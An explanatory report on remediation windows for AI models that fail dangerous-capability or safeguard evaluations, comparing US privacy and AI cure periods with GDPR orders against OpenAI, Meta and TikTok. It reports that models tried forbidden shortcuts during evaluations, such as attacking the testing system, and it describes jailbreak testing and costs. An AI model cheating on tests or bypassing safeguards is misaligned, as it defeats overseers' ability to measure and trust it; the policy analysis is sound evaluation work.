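# Remediation windows and continued deployment after a failed safety evaluation

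## What a remediation window is and what it means for an AI model to fail an evaluation

A remediation window is a period in which a firm may keep operating while it fixes a fault or violation that someone has found. Regulators allow such periods for privacy notices, aircraft, cars and nuclear plants, among other things. There is little settled practice for AI models. When a test shows that a model can do something seriously harmful, or that people can get around its protections, the developer may want to keep the model running during the repair. Someone then has to decide whether to allow this, for how long, and when the repair counts as done.

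Two cases show how much the answers can differ. The first is in the California Attorney General's *CCPA Enforcement Case Examples*, a list of early cases under the state's consumer privacy law. An online classified-ads business had a privacy policy that left out rights the law requires businesses to explain. The attorney general's office sent a notice giving the business 30 days to fix the problem. The business rewrote the policy, but with so much legal jargon that the office sent a second notice, and the business rewrote it again. Under the statute, as quoted in the law firm Cooley's (2021) summary of these cases, a business is in violation only if it fails to cure the problem within 30 days of notice, so before that point the violation was only alleged.

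In the other case, users lost access to the model about a day after US officials learned of the problem. On the evening of Thursday, June 11, 2026, Amazon told the officials that its researchers had found a way around the safeguards of Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had released two days before. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), officials phoned Anthropic at 1 p.m. on Friday and gave it 90 minutes to take the model down. A letter imposing export controls followed at about 5:30, and users had lost access by about 10 p.m., though they regained it on July 1.

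Some of this difference comes from the stakes, since a working method of attack on computer systems can do a lot of harm in a weekend, much faster than a missing paragraph in a privacy policy. But the classified-ads business also had a statute that fixed both the number of days and the event that started the count. Neither Anthropic nor the officials had such a rule to cite. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company complained that the letter gave no specifics of the security concern.

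### The five parts of a window

A window has five parts: what starts it, how long it runs, what limits apply in the meantime, who verifies the fix, and what happens if the time runs out.

A remediation window usually starts with a notice from an authority. Cooley read California's attorney general as accepting notice from outsiders too, so a consumer's email or an advocacy group's published report could start the 30-day window. AI raises the same question of whose notice counts, because the person who finds a bypass may be a customer, a competitor or a hobbyist. Letting any such report start a window would leave the developer with many open at once, most of them over trivial problems, while requiring an official finding could leave a fault unfixed for weeks before the window even starts.

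It is harder to say how long a window should run. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) gives one of the few worked answers for AI. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough in a given use. This one assumes that a developer will correct its deployment within one month of noticing that risk is rising towards a threshold. Clymer and colleagues call the month an arbitrary stand-in for a conservative estimate of the time the developer needs. It is in effect a remediation window, though unusually it opens before the threshold is crossed.

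Let R(d) be an upper bound on the risk the model could pose within the next d days if its safeguards suddenly stopped working. A developer that needs d days for a repair may keep the model up in the meantime only if R(d) stays below the threshold T. If the unprotected model would pass the threshold within a week, a month-long window is indefensible, and the developer has to repair faster or cut off access. Thirty days for a privacy policy and a few hours for a cyberattack tool could both satisfy the same rule. The weak point is R, which depends on experts' judgments about how many people would attempt an attack and how much effort they would put in.

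Temporary limits during the fix, called interim measures, can lower R and so allow more time for it. California imposed none on the classified-ads business. An AI developer can block a whole category of requests, suspend suspicious accounts, or withdraw the model from some customers.

Whether a fix is accepted can depend on who verifies it. The classified-ads business evidently thought it had finished after its first rewrite, but the attorney general's office disagreed. The jargon would have stayed if the firm had been the judge. For an AI model, the verifier may be the developer, an outside testing firm or a government institute, and they may well reach different verdicts on the same fix.

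When a remediation window expires, the result can be a fine, an order or a withdrawal. In California, the alleged violation becomes an actual violation. In Clymer and colleagues' scheme, the developer strengthens the faulty safeguards or, in an extreme case, restricts access, but the developer applies this policy to itself.

A remediation window is different from a grace period, though people sometimes confuse the two. A grace period is the time between the passing of a new law and the day authorities begin to enforce it. It applies to everyone, whether or not they have done anything wrong, and ends on a set date. California's attorney general began enforcing the state's privacy law on July 1, 2020, so the time firms had before then was a grace period. The 30 days after a notice are a remediation window, because they begin with a fault in a particular firm.

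### Dangerous-capability evaluations

The privacy policy was clearly defective, but "failure" is harder to define for an AI model because developers run two quite different kinds of test.

A dangerous-capability evaluation measures whether a model can do something seriously harmful, such as find and exploit unknown software flaws or guide a beginner towards a biological weapon. Testers try to use a version without safeguards, so that refusals do not hide what the model can do. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) call this a pre-mitigation evaluation in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*. The developer compares the result with a capability threshold, a preset level of dangerous ability at which stronger safeguards become compulsory. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, surveyed twelve company policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found such thresholds in nine.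 For example, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry if it can meaningfully help a novice create a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021.

A model "fails" a capability evaluation by doing well enough to cross the threshold. Developers usually respond by adding safeguards, which leave the capability itself in place. OpenAI's policy requires safeguards before deployment at the High level, and also during development at a higher level called "Critical". Developers can try to keep dangerous material out of the training data, and the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) mentions early evidence that this can work without removing harmless knowledge. But this is an option for the next model and does little for one already in use. So a developer cannot really remedy a failed capability evaluation by passing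 the same test later. It has to show that its safeguards work, which the other kind of test measures.

### Safeguard evaluations

A safeguard evaluation, or post-mitigation evaluation, measures whether the protections stop people from obtaining the dangerous capability. In the version that Clymer and colleagues describe, experts first write a set of harmful requests that represents the realistic ways to cause harm. A red team, which the developer pays to attack its own system, then tries to get the system to answer those requests. Graders score each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unprotected model). The result is a curve for each attacker that shows requests fulfilled against hours of effort. If the system would have banned an attacker's account, the developer adds the time it takes to get a new one to that attacker's hours.

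The developer then feeds the curves into a model of "uplift", the risk that the AI adds to what exists without it. This step also needs the capability results, because weak safeguards matter little if the model is harmless. Bowen and colleagues used models that are now old to illustrate why capability scores alone are not enough. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both answered 70 to 75% of a set of hazardous chemistry questions correctly, but when the researchers turned the questions into openly dangerous requests, GPT-4o complied with half of them and o1 with fewer than 15%.

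A model fails a safeguard evaluation when someone gets past its safeguards. The technique used is called a jailbreak, and it is universal if it works across a whole class of harmful requests. Some jailbreaks can be patched. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company trained a new safety classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers, and that it blocked the technique from Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. The classifier also stops a larger number of innocent coding requests. The 99% figure covers only that technique and doesn't measure how well the system resists new ones.

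If a single successful jailbreak counted as failure, no model would pass. AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested by late 2025, though some took far more effort than others. Its experts needed ten minutes to jailbreak one model and more than seven hours to jailbreak another released six months later. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the nonprofit FAR.AI, measures this effort in dollars. It counts a jailbreak as universal if it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. For Grok 4.5, $58 was enough to develop an attack that worked in every domain tested. FAR.AI's testers found no such attack for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one with their tools would cost over $14,000. They cautioned that this does not certify the models as safe, and that a skilled attacker would do better than their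 figures suggest.

So a pass mark has to be a level of cost or severity, and there is no agreed one. Anthropic distinguishes minor jailbreaks, which unlock only behavior that was probably harmless anyway, from narrow harmful ones and from universal ones. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others it has begun drafting a severity score with four criteria:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
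- how many different offensive tasks it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily others can find it

These seem like sensible things to ask, but Anthropic published the proposal on the day it regained permission to offer Fable 5, and it classifies every jailbreak of that model reported so far as "minor".

A passing result also doesn't last, because new attacks appear and more people try them. AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* therefore include a plan for regular reassessment after release. Clymer and colleagues give an example in which the developer updates its model and classifiers against newly found jailbreaks every 24 hours. Under that schedule, most repairs would be routine maintenance, and a formal remediation window would matter only for faults too serious or too hard to fix through the daily update.

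### How either result can be wrong

A capability evaluation can miss what a model can do because the testers did not draw it out, a problem known as weak elicitation. The simplest cause is a low cap on tokens, the fragments of text a model produces as it works through a long task. AISI's *More compute, more capability* raised the cap on the institute's cybersecurity tasks from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million. The length of task that the best models completed 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need, rose from roughly 2 hours to 14. If a model's score is still climbing when the tokens run out, the score is only a lower bound. A model that stayed under a threshold may therefore have passed because the test stopped early, in which case no remediation window opens because nobody knows there is anything to fix.

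Evaluations can also overstate a model's abilities, because a model that cheats successfully may lack the skill being tested. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model examined sometimes tried to reach the goal by forbidden shortcuts, such as searching the internet for the solution or attacking the testing system. AISI therefore checks its transcripts by hand, and it notes that cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

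The meaning of a test result also depends on what it is compared with. A test may show that a model finds software flaws that many other tools can also find. Anthropic made this argument about the Amazon report. It found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried, down to the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit. If so, the bypass was real but gave an attacker almost nothing new.

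How much weight this deserves depends on the baseline. OpenAI's biology threshold compares models with the tools of 2021. Under a fixed baseline like that, a model can count as dangerous even though its competitors offer the same help, and withdrawing it alone would achieve little. If the baseline is instead whatever is on sale today, each new model adds only a little, so the models on the market can end up far past the original threshold without any of them failing. Neither baseline is clearly right. Comparison with present tools seems more relevant to deciding whether to pull one model this week, because it is closer to what the withdrawal would change. A fixed baseline is safer for setting the threshold in the first place.

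Safeguard evaluation scores also don't directly measure harm. AISI cautions that a model's compliance with a dangerous request may not indicate risk, because the answer can be wrong or too technical for a novice to use.

### Forms of deployment

Whether a developer can use a window at all depends on how it has released the model.

| Form | Who can use the model | Can the developer narrow access? | Can it withdraw the model? |
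|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | The developer's own staff and systems | Yes, person by person | Yes |
| Selected partners | Organizations the developer has approved | Yes, partner by partner | Yes |
| General access through the developer's servers | Anyone with an account, sometimes by way of a cloud company | Yes, by type of request or type of user | Yes, within hours |
| Open weights | Anyone who downloads the model's parameters | No | No |

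Internal use belongs on the list because a dangerous model can do harm or be stolen before any customer has access to it. Access for selected partners is the easiest form to reopen. Mythos 5 has the same underlying model as Fable 5 but fewer safeguards, and Anthropic had given it only to a small group of partners for defensive security work. The government approved its return to a set of US organizations on June 26, four days before it lifted the controls on both models.

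Once a model is generally available, a developer can narrow access only as far as it can tell users apart. The June directive barred only foreign nationals, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut the model off for everyone. A firm that wants the option of a partial withdrawal has to build identity checks beforehand. Even after a complete withdrawal, users keep the answers they already have.

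Once a developer releases a model's weights, anyone with a copy can easily remove its trained refusals and switch off any monitoring around it. AISI points out that the developer can no longer patch weaknesses, because it no longer hosts the model. It can publish a better version, but nobody has to install it, so any time for repair has to come before release. In late 2025, AISI estimated that the best open models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones, so a capability that a developer withdraws from a closed model for repair today may be available for download, without safeguards, within a year.

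## Notice and time to cure in American privacy and AI laws

A remediation window in American state privacy laws is usually a cure period, a fixed number of days after notice in which a firm can fix a violation and avoid some or all of the penalties. Texas and Colorado have since put cure periods into AI laws. Most of the evidence about how firms use the time comes from the privacy laws, because they are older.

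### California's 30 days

The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) originally allowed the attorney general to sue a business that had not fixed an alleged violation within 30 days of notice. *CCPA Update* (Hutnik, Schneider and Wietelman, 2021) gives the maximum penalties as $2,500 for each violation and $7,500 for each intentional one.

The first year's notices went to data brokers, marketing companies, media outlets, online retailers and businesses that handled children's information. In July 2021 Attorney General Rob Bonta announced that 75% of the businesses had acted to comply within 30 days. The other 25% were either still within their 30 days or under investigation, according to Regulatory Oversight's *California Attorney General Sees Great Progress with CCPA Enforcement* (2021).

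ZwillGen's *First Year of CCPA Enforcement is Dominated by the “Cure” Period* (2021) reports that nobody had yet paid a public fine under the law. The California Attorney General's office had published about 30 example cases, and Hutnik and colleagues note that all of them ended in a cure. But the office chose which cases to publish, so the list can't show how often companies failed to cure after receiving a notice.

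The attorney general alleged that the cosmetics retailer Sephora had not told customers it was selling their personal information and had ignored opt-out requests sent through a browser setting called the Global Privacy Control. Sephora did not fix the alleged violations within 30 days, and in 2022 it settled for $1.2 million and a set of court-enforceable duties. *Comparing U.S. Comprehensive State Privacy Laws* (2023), from the Network Advertising Initiative, a trade group for online advertising firms, treats the case as a warning about ignoring a cure period. That seems right. Compliance with opt-out requests was a main focus of the first year's notices, and firms that answered them in time paid nothing, so Sephora was in practice penalized for not responding to its notice.

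The mandatory cure period ended on January 1, 2023, when amendments from the California Privacy Rights Act, a ballot measure approved in 2020, took effect. California's attorney general and its privacy agency may still give a firm time to fix a problem, but the firm is no longer entitled to it. According to the Network Advertising Initiative, the usual reason for letting cure rights expire is that firms deserve some leniency while they learn a new law but should eventually comply without waiting for a notice.

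### What Connecticut's attorney general found

Connecticut's privacy law took effect in July 2023 with a 60-day cure period, which applied only if the attorney general thought a cure was possible. Connecticut's attorney general has published more than California's about what happened after companies received notice letters.

In the first six months the office sent over a dozen cure notices, ten of them about privacy policies. Some policies left out consumers' rights altogether, and others had opt-out links that did not work. Several companies fixed these problems quickly, and some improved parts of their policies that the office had not complained about. But in its *Report to the General Assembly's General Law Committee* (2024), the office would not say how many companies had fully cured their violations. A number of the fixes fell short, and every case needed more follow-up. This casts some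 doubt on California's 75%, because a business can act within 30 days without fully fixing the problem. The Californian classified-ads business, for example, had to rewrite its privacy policy twice.

By the end of 2024 the Connecticut Attorney General's office had sent more than two dozen notices about privacy policies, and nearly all the companies had taken steps to comply. Some cures went further than rewording a policy. A telehealth company that had not been getting proper consent to process health data changed its consent process and carried out a formal risk assessment after receiving a cure notice, according to the office's *Updated Enforcement Report Pursuant to Connecticut Data Privacy Act* (2025).

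One company, the ticket seller TicketNetwork, did not fix its violations within the window. Its privacy notice was largely unreadable and left out key rights, and the methods it offered for exercising rights did not work. The office wrote to the company on November 9, 2023, giving it until January 8, 2024. TicketNetwork repeatedly told the office that it had fixed the problems when it had not, according to the Connecticut Attorney General's *Attorney General Tong Announces $85,000 Settlement with TicketNetwork* (2025). It finished the fixes only in December 2024, about 11 months late, and paid $85,000 in July 2025. Anyone could have checked TicketNetwork's claims by reading its website, but a false claim that an AI model's safeguards now work would be much harder to catch.

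Connecticut's right to cure expired at the end of 2024, but the attorney general's office still writes to companies first. In August 2025 it joined California and Colorado in sending letters to businesses that seemed to be ignoring the Global Privacy Control, and asked them to comply immediately.

The Connecticut Attorney General's office also sends fewer violation notices when the problem is complicated. In the first year of the state's stronger rules on minors' privacy, it sent only two and relied mostly on requests for information. Its *CTDPA Enforcement Report 2025* (2026) explains that many of these issues, such as whether a platform's design keeps children online for longer, are complex, aren't visible on the face of a document, and "are not easily 'fixed.'" The high cure rates come mainly from fixing missing paragraphs and broken links, so they are a poor guide to faults that take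 months of engineering to understand.

### Where the right expires

State laws differ on whether the right to cure expires. The table gives the main examples from the Network Advertising Initiative's comparison, as the laws stood in July 2023. Later amendments may have changed some of the dates.

| State | Days to cure | When the right ends |
|---|---|---|
| California | 30 | January 1, 2023 |
| Connecticut | 60 | December 31, 2024 |
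| Colorado | 60 | January 1, 2025 |
| Delaware | 60 | December 31, 2025 |
| Montana | 60 | April 1, 2026 |
| Indiana | 30 | No end date |
| Iowa | 90 | No end date |
| Tennessee | 60 | No end date |
| Texas | 30 | No end date |
| Utah | 30 | No end date |
| Virginia | 30 | No end date |

Florida leaves the choice to its attorney general, who may offer a firm 45 days.

European data protection authorities can set a deadline for each order, but each of these laws sets a single cure period for every violation it covers. A business in Iowa gets three times as long as one in Virginia to fix the same broken link. Under the same law, a business that sells health data without consent gets as long as one with a typing error in its privacy policy. A fixed period has some value because it is predictable, but it doesn't reflect how much harm a violation can do before it is fixed.

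### Texas: 60 days and two sizes of penalty

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act took effect on January 1, 2026. Among other things, it forbids developing or deploying an AI system with the intent to encourage suicide, violence or crime, or to discriminate unlawfully. Only the attorney general can bring a case under the Act, though licensing agencies can add some sanctions.

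A case can begin with a complaint through the attorney general's website. The attorney general may then demand information from the firm, including the system's known limitations and a high-level description of its safeguards. If the attorney general decides that the firm has broken the law, the firm must get a written notice naming the provisions at issue. It then has 60 days. To escape a lawsuit it must actually cure the violation and also send a written statement that it has:

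- cured the violation
- supplied documents showing how
- made any changes to its internal policies needed to prevent a repeat

Section 541.154 of the Texas Business and Commerce Code, the cure provision in the state's privacy law, is similar but gives firms only 30 days. It also requires them to tell the affected consumer that they have dealt with the problem, if they have the consumer's contact details. The AI act allows 60 days and does not include that duty.

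Under the *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, a firm that doesn't cure owes $10,000 to $12,000 for each violation that a court considers curable, and $80,000 to $200,000 for each one it considers uncurable. The firm also owes $2,000 to $40,000 for each day that a violation continues. The act doesn't specify whether the 60 days of the cure window count toward this daily penalty. If a court counted them, the penalty for those days alone could reach $2.4 million.

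The act doesn't define "curable" either. On the least demanding reading, a violation is curable if the firm can stop it, which covers almost any violation because a firm can always switch a system off. On a stricter reading, the firm must also be able to undo the effects. A missing disclosure would then usually be curable, but a violation would not be if a chatbot had already encouraged someone to kill himself, however quickly the developer changed the chatbot. The stricter reading makes more sense of the large gap in penalties, since the higher amount can then reflect harm that can't be undone. But a firm must decide how to respond to the notice long before a court rules on which reading applies.

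The same ambiguity would arise with a dangerous AI model. A developer may be able to block a jailbreak in a day, so the fault looks curable, but the patch would not take back any weapon instructions someone had already obtained with the jailbreak.

The Texas act bars the attorney general from suing before the 60th day after notice, with no exception for violations that are urgent or impossible to cure. The bar also applies to requests for an injunction, a court order to stop doing something. The developer of a system designed to encourage self-harm could therefore keep it running for two months before the attorney general could ask a court to stop it under this act, though other laws might allow faster action. This seems hard to defend, because a firm's need for time to repair a fault may justify protecting it from fines but is a weak reason to keep a court from limiting the product in the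 meantime.

Two other provisions limit liability after a failed evaluation. A defendant isn't liable if someone else uses its system in a forbidden way, which would cover most jailbreaks. It also isn't liable if it discovers the violation through testing, including red-team testing. This second rule gives firms a reason to look for faults, but unlike the cure provision, it has no deadline and doesn't expressly require a fix. Read literally, it would protect a firm that found a violation in its own tests and did nothing, though a court might well refuse to read it that way.

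### Colorado: a cure period until 2030

Colorado passed a broad law on high-risk AI in 2024 and replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect. The new act, which applies from January 1, 2027, covers automated systems that materially influence decisions about jobs, loans, housing, health care and similar matters. It mostly requires firms to inform people and to offer them human review after an adverse decision. The act does not address dangerous capabilities, but its cure period is a useful contrast to Texas's.

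Until January 1, 2030, Colorado's attorney general must give a firm notice and 60 days to cure a violation before acting, if the attorney general thinks a cure is possible. A firm that has broken the law knowingly or repeatedly has no right to a cure period. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That’s Not Enough* (2026) puts the maximum penalty at $20,000 per violation. It also notes that the Federal Trade Commission has suggested that federal law may override the act, so it's uncertain how much of the act will ever apply.

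Sources differ on what the attorney general must wait 60 days to do. *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*, published by the law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon the day after the bill passed, says the cure period applies only to civil penalties and that the attorney general can seek an injunction without waiting. A Colorado General Assembly fiscal note (2026), dated a few days earlier, gives a similar but narrower account, in which a firm that cures in time avoids penalties but the attorney general may still seek an injunction to prevent future violations. By contrast, the official summary of the enacted bill, the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), describes the notice as coming before "an action", with no exception for injunctions. An earlier version of the bill required notice before "any enforcement action", which would have delayed injunctions too.

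The law firm's reading is the most specific and came after the final vote, so it is probably the better guide. If it is correct, Colorado, unlike Texas, separates the decision to punish a firm for a fault from the decision to let it carry on as before while it repairs the fault. A court could order a lender with a defective notice to stop using the system for loan decisions, even during the lender's 60 days free of fines. For AI models this is much better than the Texan approach, because the developer keeps its reason to cooperate and the public doesn't have to bear the full risk throughout the window.

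### The frontier AI laws

Unlike the Texas and Colorado acts, California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, deals specifically with developers of the most advanced models. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that the law requires these developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, and that it sets up a system for reporting critical safety incidents.

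The California Legislature's *California § 22757.15* (2025), the section on penalties, has no cure period. A large developer is liable for up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if it fails to publish a required document, makes a prohibited false or misleading statement, fails to report an incident, or doesn't follow its own framework. Only the attorney general can sue. The section doesn't require the attorney general to send a notice first, but it doesn't prohibit one either.

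Failing an evaluation is not a violation on that list. If a model crosses a capability threshold, or a tester gets past its safeguards, the developer breaks this part of the law only if it then does something its framework rules out or fails to report a reportable incident. Whether a developer has time to fix the problem therefore depends largely on its framework. A developer that has promised to withdraw any model with inadequate safeguards has no window, while one that has promised to restore its safeguards within a month of noticing a problem, like the imagined developer in Clymer and colleagues' safety case, has a month. The penalty section holds developers to their promises but doesn't require those promises to be strict, so a developer that expects faults has a reason to give itself plenty of time.

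New York's counterpart is the RAISE Act. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 allowed the attorney general to seek penalties and injunctions, and it had no cure period. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, so the final enforcement rules may differ from those in the June bill.

### Quick compliance or a reason to wait?

The main argument for cure rights is that they fix many problems cheaply, because a letter costs much less than a lawsuit and most firms respond to it. This matters because the enforcement offices are too small to take many firms to court. Connecticut's privacy team had six full-time lawyers after an expansion, and they also review around 1,800 data breach reports a year. An earlier version of Colorado's AI bill budgeted $46,190 and less than half of one full-time position for the first year. The Network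 Advertising Initiative adds that firms need time to understand so many new and differing laws. It speaks for an industry that benefits from cure rights, but the point is fair, at least for the first year or two.

The argument against a guaranteed cure period is that it gives firms no reason to comply early. Suppose compliance costs a firm c, and the chance that the attorney general catches it is p. With a right to cure, the firm can wait for a letter before spending c. Waiting costs it p × c on average, which is less than the c it would spend by complying now.

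Take away the cure right, and a firm that waits and gets caught has to pay a fine F as well, so waiting costs p × (c + F). Complying now is then the cheaper choice only if:

F > c × (1 − p) / p

Suppose compliance costs $10,000 and a firm that doesn't comply has a 2% chance of getting caught. The fine would have to be more than $490,000 to deter it. Sephora's $1.2 million would be enough, but TicketNetwork's $85,000 would be far too small. These inputs are invented, and the model leaves out reputation, private lawsuits and the many firms that obey the law without calculating. Still, it suggests that abolishing a cure right won't deter much unless the state also catches more violators or fines them heavily.

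Defenders of cure rights can also reply that the incentive to wait can be fixed. Colorado withholds the right from knowing and repeat violators, so a firm that deliberately waits for a letter risks losing it, provided the attorney general can prove what the firm knew. An expiry date on the right limits the problem to the law's early years. Making some violations uncurable keeps fines in place where the worst harm occurs before anyone sends a notice.

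The published figures can't settle this dispute. California's 75% and Connecticut's "nearly all" show that firms usually act after they get a letter. Both sides would predict that, since a firm that had never heard of the law would fix its policy after a notice, and so would a firm that knew the law and had decided to wait. The figures also cover only the firms that got letters. Measuring deterrence would require knowing how many of the other firms were complying, and whether that number rose when the cure right ended.

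The closest thing to such evidence comes from Connecticut, and it isn't encouraging. Well over a year after the state's privacy law took effect, the Attorney General was still finding privacy notices with "glaring facial deficiencies", including some that firms had not updated for years. These firms may have been waiting to get caught, or they may not have been paying attention. Warning letters work well on inattentive firms, but regulators have to send enough of them.

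Developers of frontier AI models are much more likely to get caught than the operator of an obscure website, because there are only a few of them and customers, competitors and government institutes constantly test their models. As the chance of getting caught approaches certainty, a developer gains almost nothing by waiting for notice before complying, so a cure right does less damage to deterrence. The bigger worry is that a working jailbreak can spread to thousands of people during the 60-day cure period.

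Colorado should produce better figures on cure periods. According to Lathrop GPM's *Colorado Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision-Making Technology*, the attorney general must report every year from January 2028 on enforcement actions and the cure periods offered. The earlier version of the bill would also have required the number of cure periods that firms failed to meet and the number of cases where no cure was possible. Even these counts would omit firms that never got a notice. If the state also checked a random sample of firms before and after the right to cure expires in 2030, it could find out whether the cure period had encouraged firms to delay compliance.

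## Deadlines and bans in European data protection

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives firms no fixed cure period like the American ones. The regulator decides in each case whether to allow any time. Under Article 58(2)(d), it can order a firm to bring its use of personal data into line with the law within a remediation window whose length the regulator sets, and the firm carries on in the meantime. Under point (f), it can limit the use of data temporarily or permanently, up to a complete ban, and the limit can start at once.

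Point (j) gives regulators a narrower power to suspend transfers of data to a country outside the EU. A suspension is a kind of ban, but the regulator can delay its start, and the delay then serves as a remediation window. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) supervises many American and Chinese technology firms because their European headquarters are in Dublin. It used points (d) and (j) together against both Meta and TikTok.

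*Cease processing orders under the GDPR*, from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, argues that orders to stop processing data can hurt companies more than fines, even though GDPR fines can reach 4% of a company's worldwide turnover. It adds that regulators would need clear procedural safeguards to use this power.

### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

On March 30, 2023, the president of Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, imposed a temporary limit under point (f) on OpenAI's use of Italian users' data. He acted alone under an urgency procedure, and the authority's board ratified the order on April 8. The order took effect when OpenAI received it. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, OpenAI had 20 days to report what it had done to comply. OpenAI responded by blocking access to ChatGPT in Italy.

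The Garante had only just opened its investigation, so its concerns about ChatGPT were suspicions, not findings. Simmons & Simmons' *The Italian supervisory authority temporarily suspended ChatGPT* (2023) lists a lack of information for users among them. The final decision, Garante's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024), restates two others: that ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about people, and that it had no filter to check users' ages, although OpenAI intended it only for those over 13.

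Blocking Italian users kept Italian children away from ChatGPT, but someone in France could presumably still ask about an Italian and get a false answer.

OpenAI offered to meet the Garante on April 3, and its managers spoke to the board by video two days later. By April 7 it had asked the Garante to lift the ban. The Garante answered on April 11 with nine measures, set out in Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023). OpenAI had to complete seven of them by April 30, and the ban would lift once it had:

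- publish a notice explaining how it used people's data to train its models, including the data of people who had never used ChatGPT
- let those people object
- let people have false statements about them corrected, or deleted if correction was technically impossible
- show users the privacy notice when they registered or came back
- stop citing its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data, and rely on their consent or on its own "legitimate interest"
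- let users object to that training, if it chose legitimate interest
- ask all users in Italy for their age and turn away those who gave an age under 18

The other two measures had later deadlines. OpenAI had until May 15 to run an information campaign in the Italian media and until May 31 to submit a plan for properly verifying ages, which it had to start carrying out by September 30.

The Garante therefore used both powers at once, with a ban until the first seven measures were in place and a remediation window for the rest. For example, it accepted asking users their age as an interim measure, even though children can lie, and gave OpenAI five months after the April deadline to start on a better age check while the service kept running.

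The Garante also accepted a substitute for correcting false statements about people. A company can fix an entry in an ordinary database, but a language model has no single entry to edit when its output is false. The ban might never have ended if the Garante had insisted on accurate answers.

ChatGPT returned to Italy on April 28, 29 days after the Garante ordered the ban. OpenAI had published the notices, added forms for objecting to training and for deleting false statements, and added an age question for Italian users. It said that correcting false statements was not yet technically possible. Under the April order, the ban lapsed once OpenAI met the seven conditions, without separate approval. OpenAI had to report what it had done, and the Garante could intervene again if the changes fell short. This light verification was reasonable in this case because anyone in Italy could check the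 website for the forms.

The Garante still punished OpenAI after the service returned, whereas a timely cure in California would have protected the company. The investigation continued for another year and a half, and in November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered a six-month information campaign. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate, at nearly 20 times its revenue in Italy during the relevant period, and said it would appeal.

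### Meta's five months

The GDPR lets firms send personal data abroad only if it stays about as well protected as in the EU. In July 2020 the EU's highest court struck down the main agreement covering transfers to the United States, because American intelligence agencies had too much access to Europeans' data. Meta kept sending Facebook users' data there under standard contracts. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) eventually decided that the contracts did not protect the data well enough.

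The Data Protection Commission's decision of May 12, 2023 gave Meta five months to suspend future transfers of European data to the United States. A further order gave the company six months to stop unlawfully processing European data, including by storing it in the United States. Matheson's *EU-US Data Transfers Back in the Spotlight Following Record €1.2bn Fine* puts the two deadlines at October 12 and November 12. The decision also fined Meta €1.2 billion, at the insistence of the European Data Protection Board, on which the EU's national regulators sit.

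The Register's *That Meta GDPR fine is €1.2B* (2023) reported that Meta did not expect to have to meet the deadlines, because it believed a new agreement, the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, would be in place first. The European Commission adopted the framework on July 10, 2023, three months before the first deadline, and companies that signed up to its rules could send data to the United States again.

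The US government may also have fixed part of the underlying problem. To get the agreement, it had put new limits on its intelligence agencies and created a court to hear Europeans' complaints. But Meta had done none of this itself, and its transfers had continued for three years after the 2020 ruling.

Whether the window was a mistake depends on the alternative. An immediate ban would have disrupted services used by hundreds of millions of people over a fault that two governments were about to resolve. But a firm that expects a rule to change has a strong incentive to use all the time it gets and prepare as little as possible. An AI developer bound only by its own safety policy can avoid its rule even more easily, by rewriting the threshold that its model has crossed.

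### TikTok's deadline during its appeal

The TikTok case concerned staff in China who could remotely access European users' data, most of which TikTok stored outside China. The DPC began its inquiry in September 2021 and sent TikTok a preliminary decision in May 2023 that already proposed suspending the transfers. It adopted the final decision, which included fines of €530 million, on April 30, 2025 and announced it in May.

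The Data Protection Commission gave TikTok six months from the end of the appeal period to stop its data transfers to China and comply. The Irish Examiner's *High Court grants TikTok stay on suspension of data transfers to China* reported that the deadline was November 29, 2025. TikTok appealed on May 27. Under Irish law, the appeal automatically paused the fines, but TikTok had to ask a court for a stay to pause the orders. The High Court granted a temporary stay in June.

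In November the same court had to decide whether to extend the stay until it had ruled on the appeal. The judge, Mulcahy (2025), in *[2025] IEHC 619*, weighed the harm that either decision would do if the appeal later went the other way. TikTok gave evidence that without a stay it would have to move thousands of jobs out of China and would not return to full capacity until 2029. Its experts estimated $1.7 billion in lost profit contribution in Europe and $3.1 billion in extra staff costs elsewhere in the group, together roughly eight times the fines. Mulcahy accepted that TikTok would probably never recover such losses from the state, even if it won.

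The DPC based its case on the privacy rights of 159 million monthly users, many of them young. It also cited TikTok's disclosure that support agents had typed some European user data into a helpdesk system hosted in China. TikTok discovered this in 2025, after saying throughout the inquiry that it stored no such data there.

Mulcahy nevertheless thought the risk during a short stay was limited. TikTok had presented uncontested evidence that no Chinese authority had ever asked for its European data. The DPC had found only that TikTok had failed to prove the data was safe, not that it was unsafe. Its formal finding of a breach covered only the period up to May 2023.

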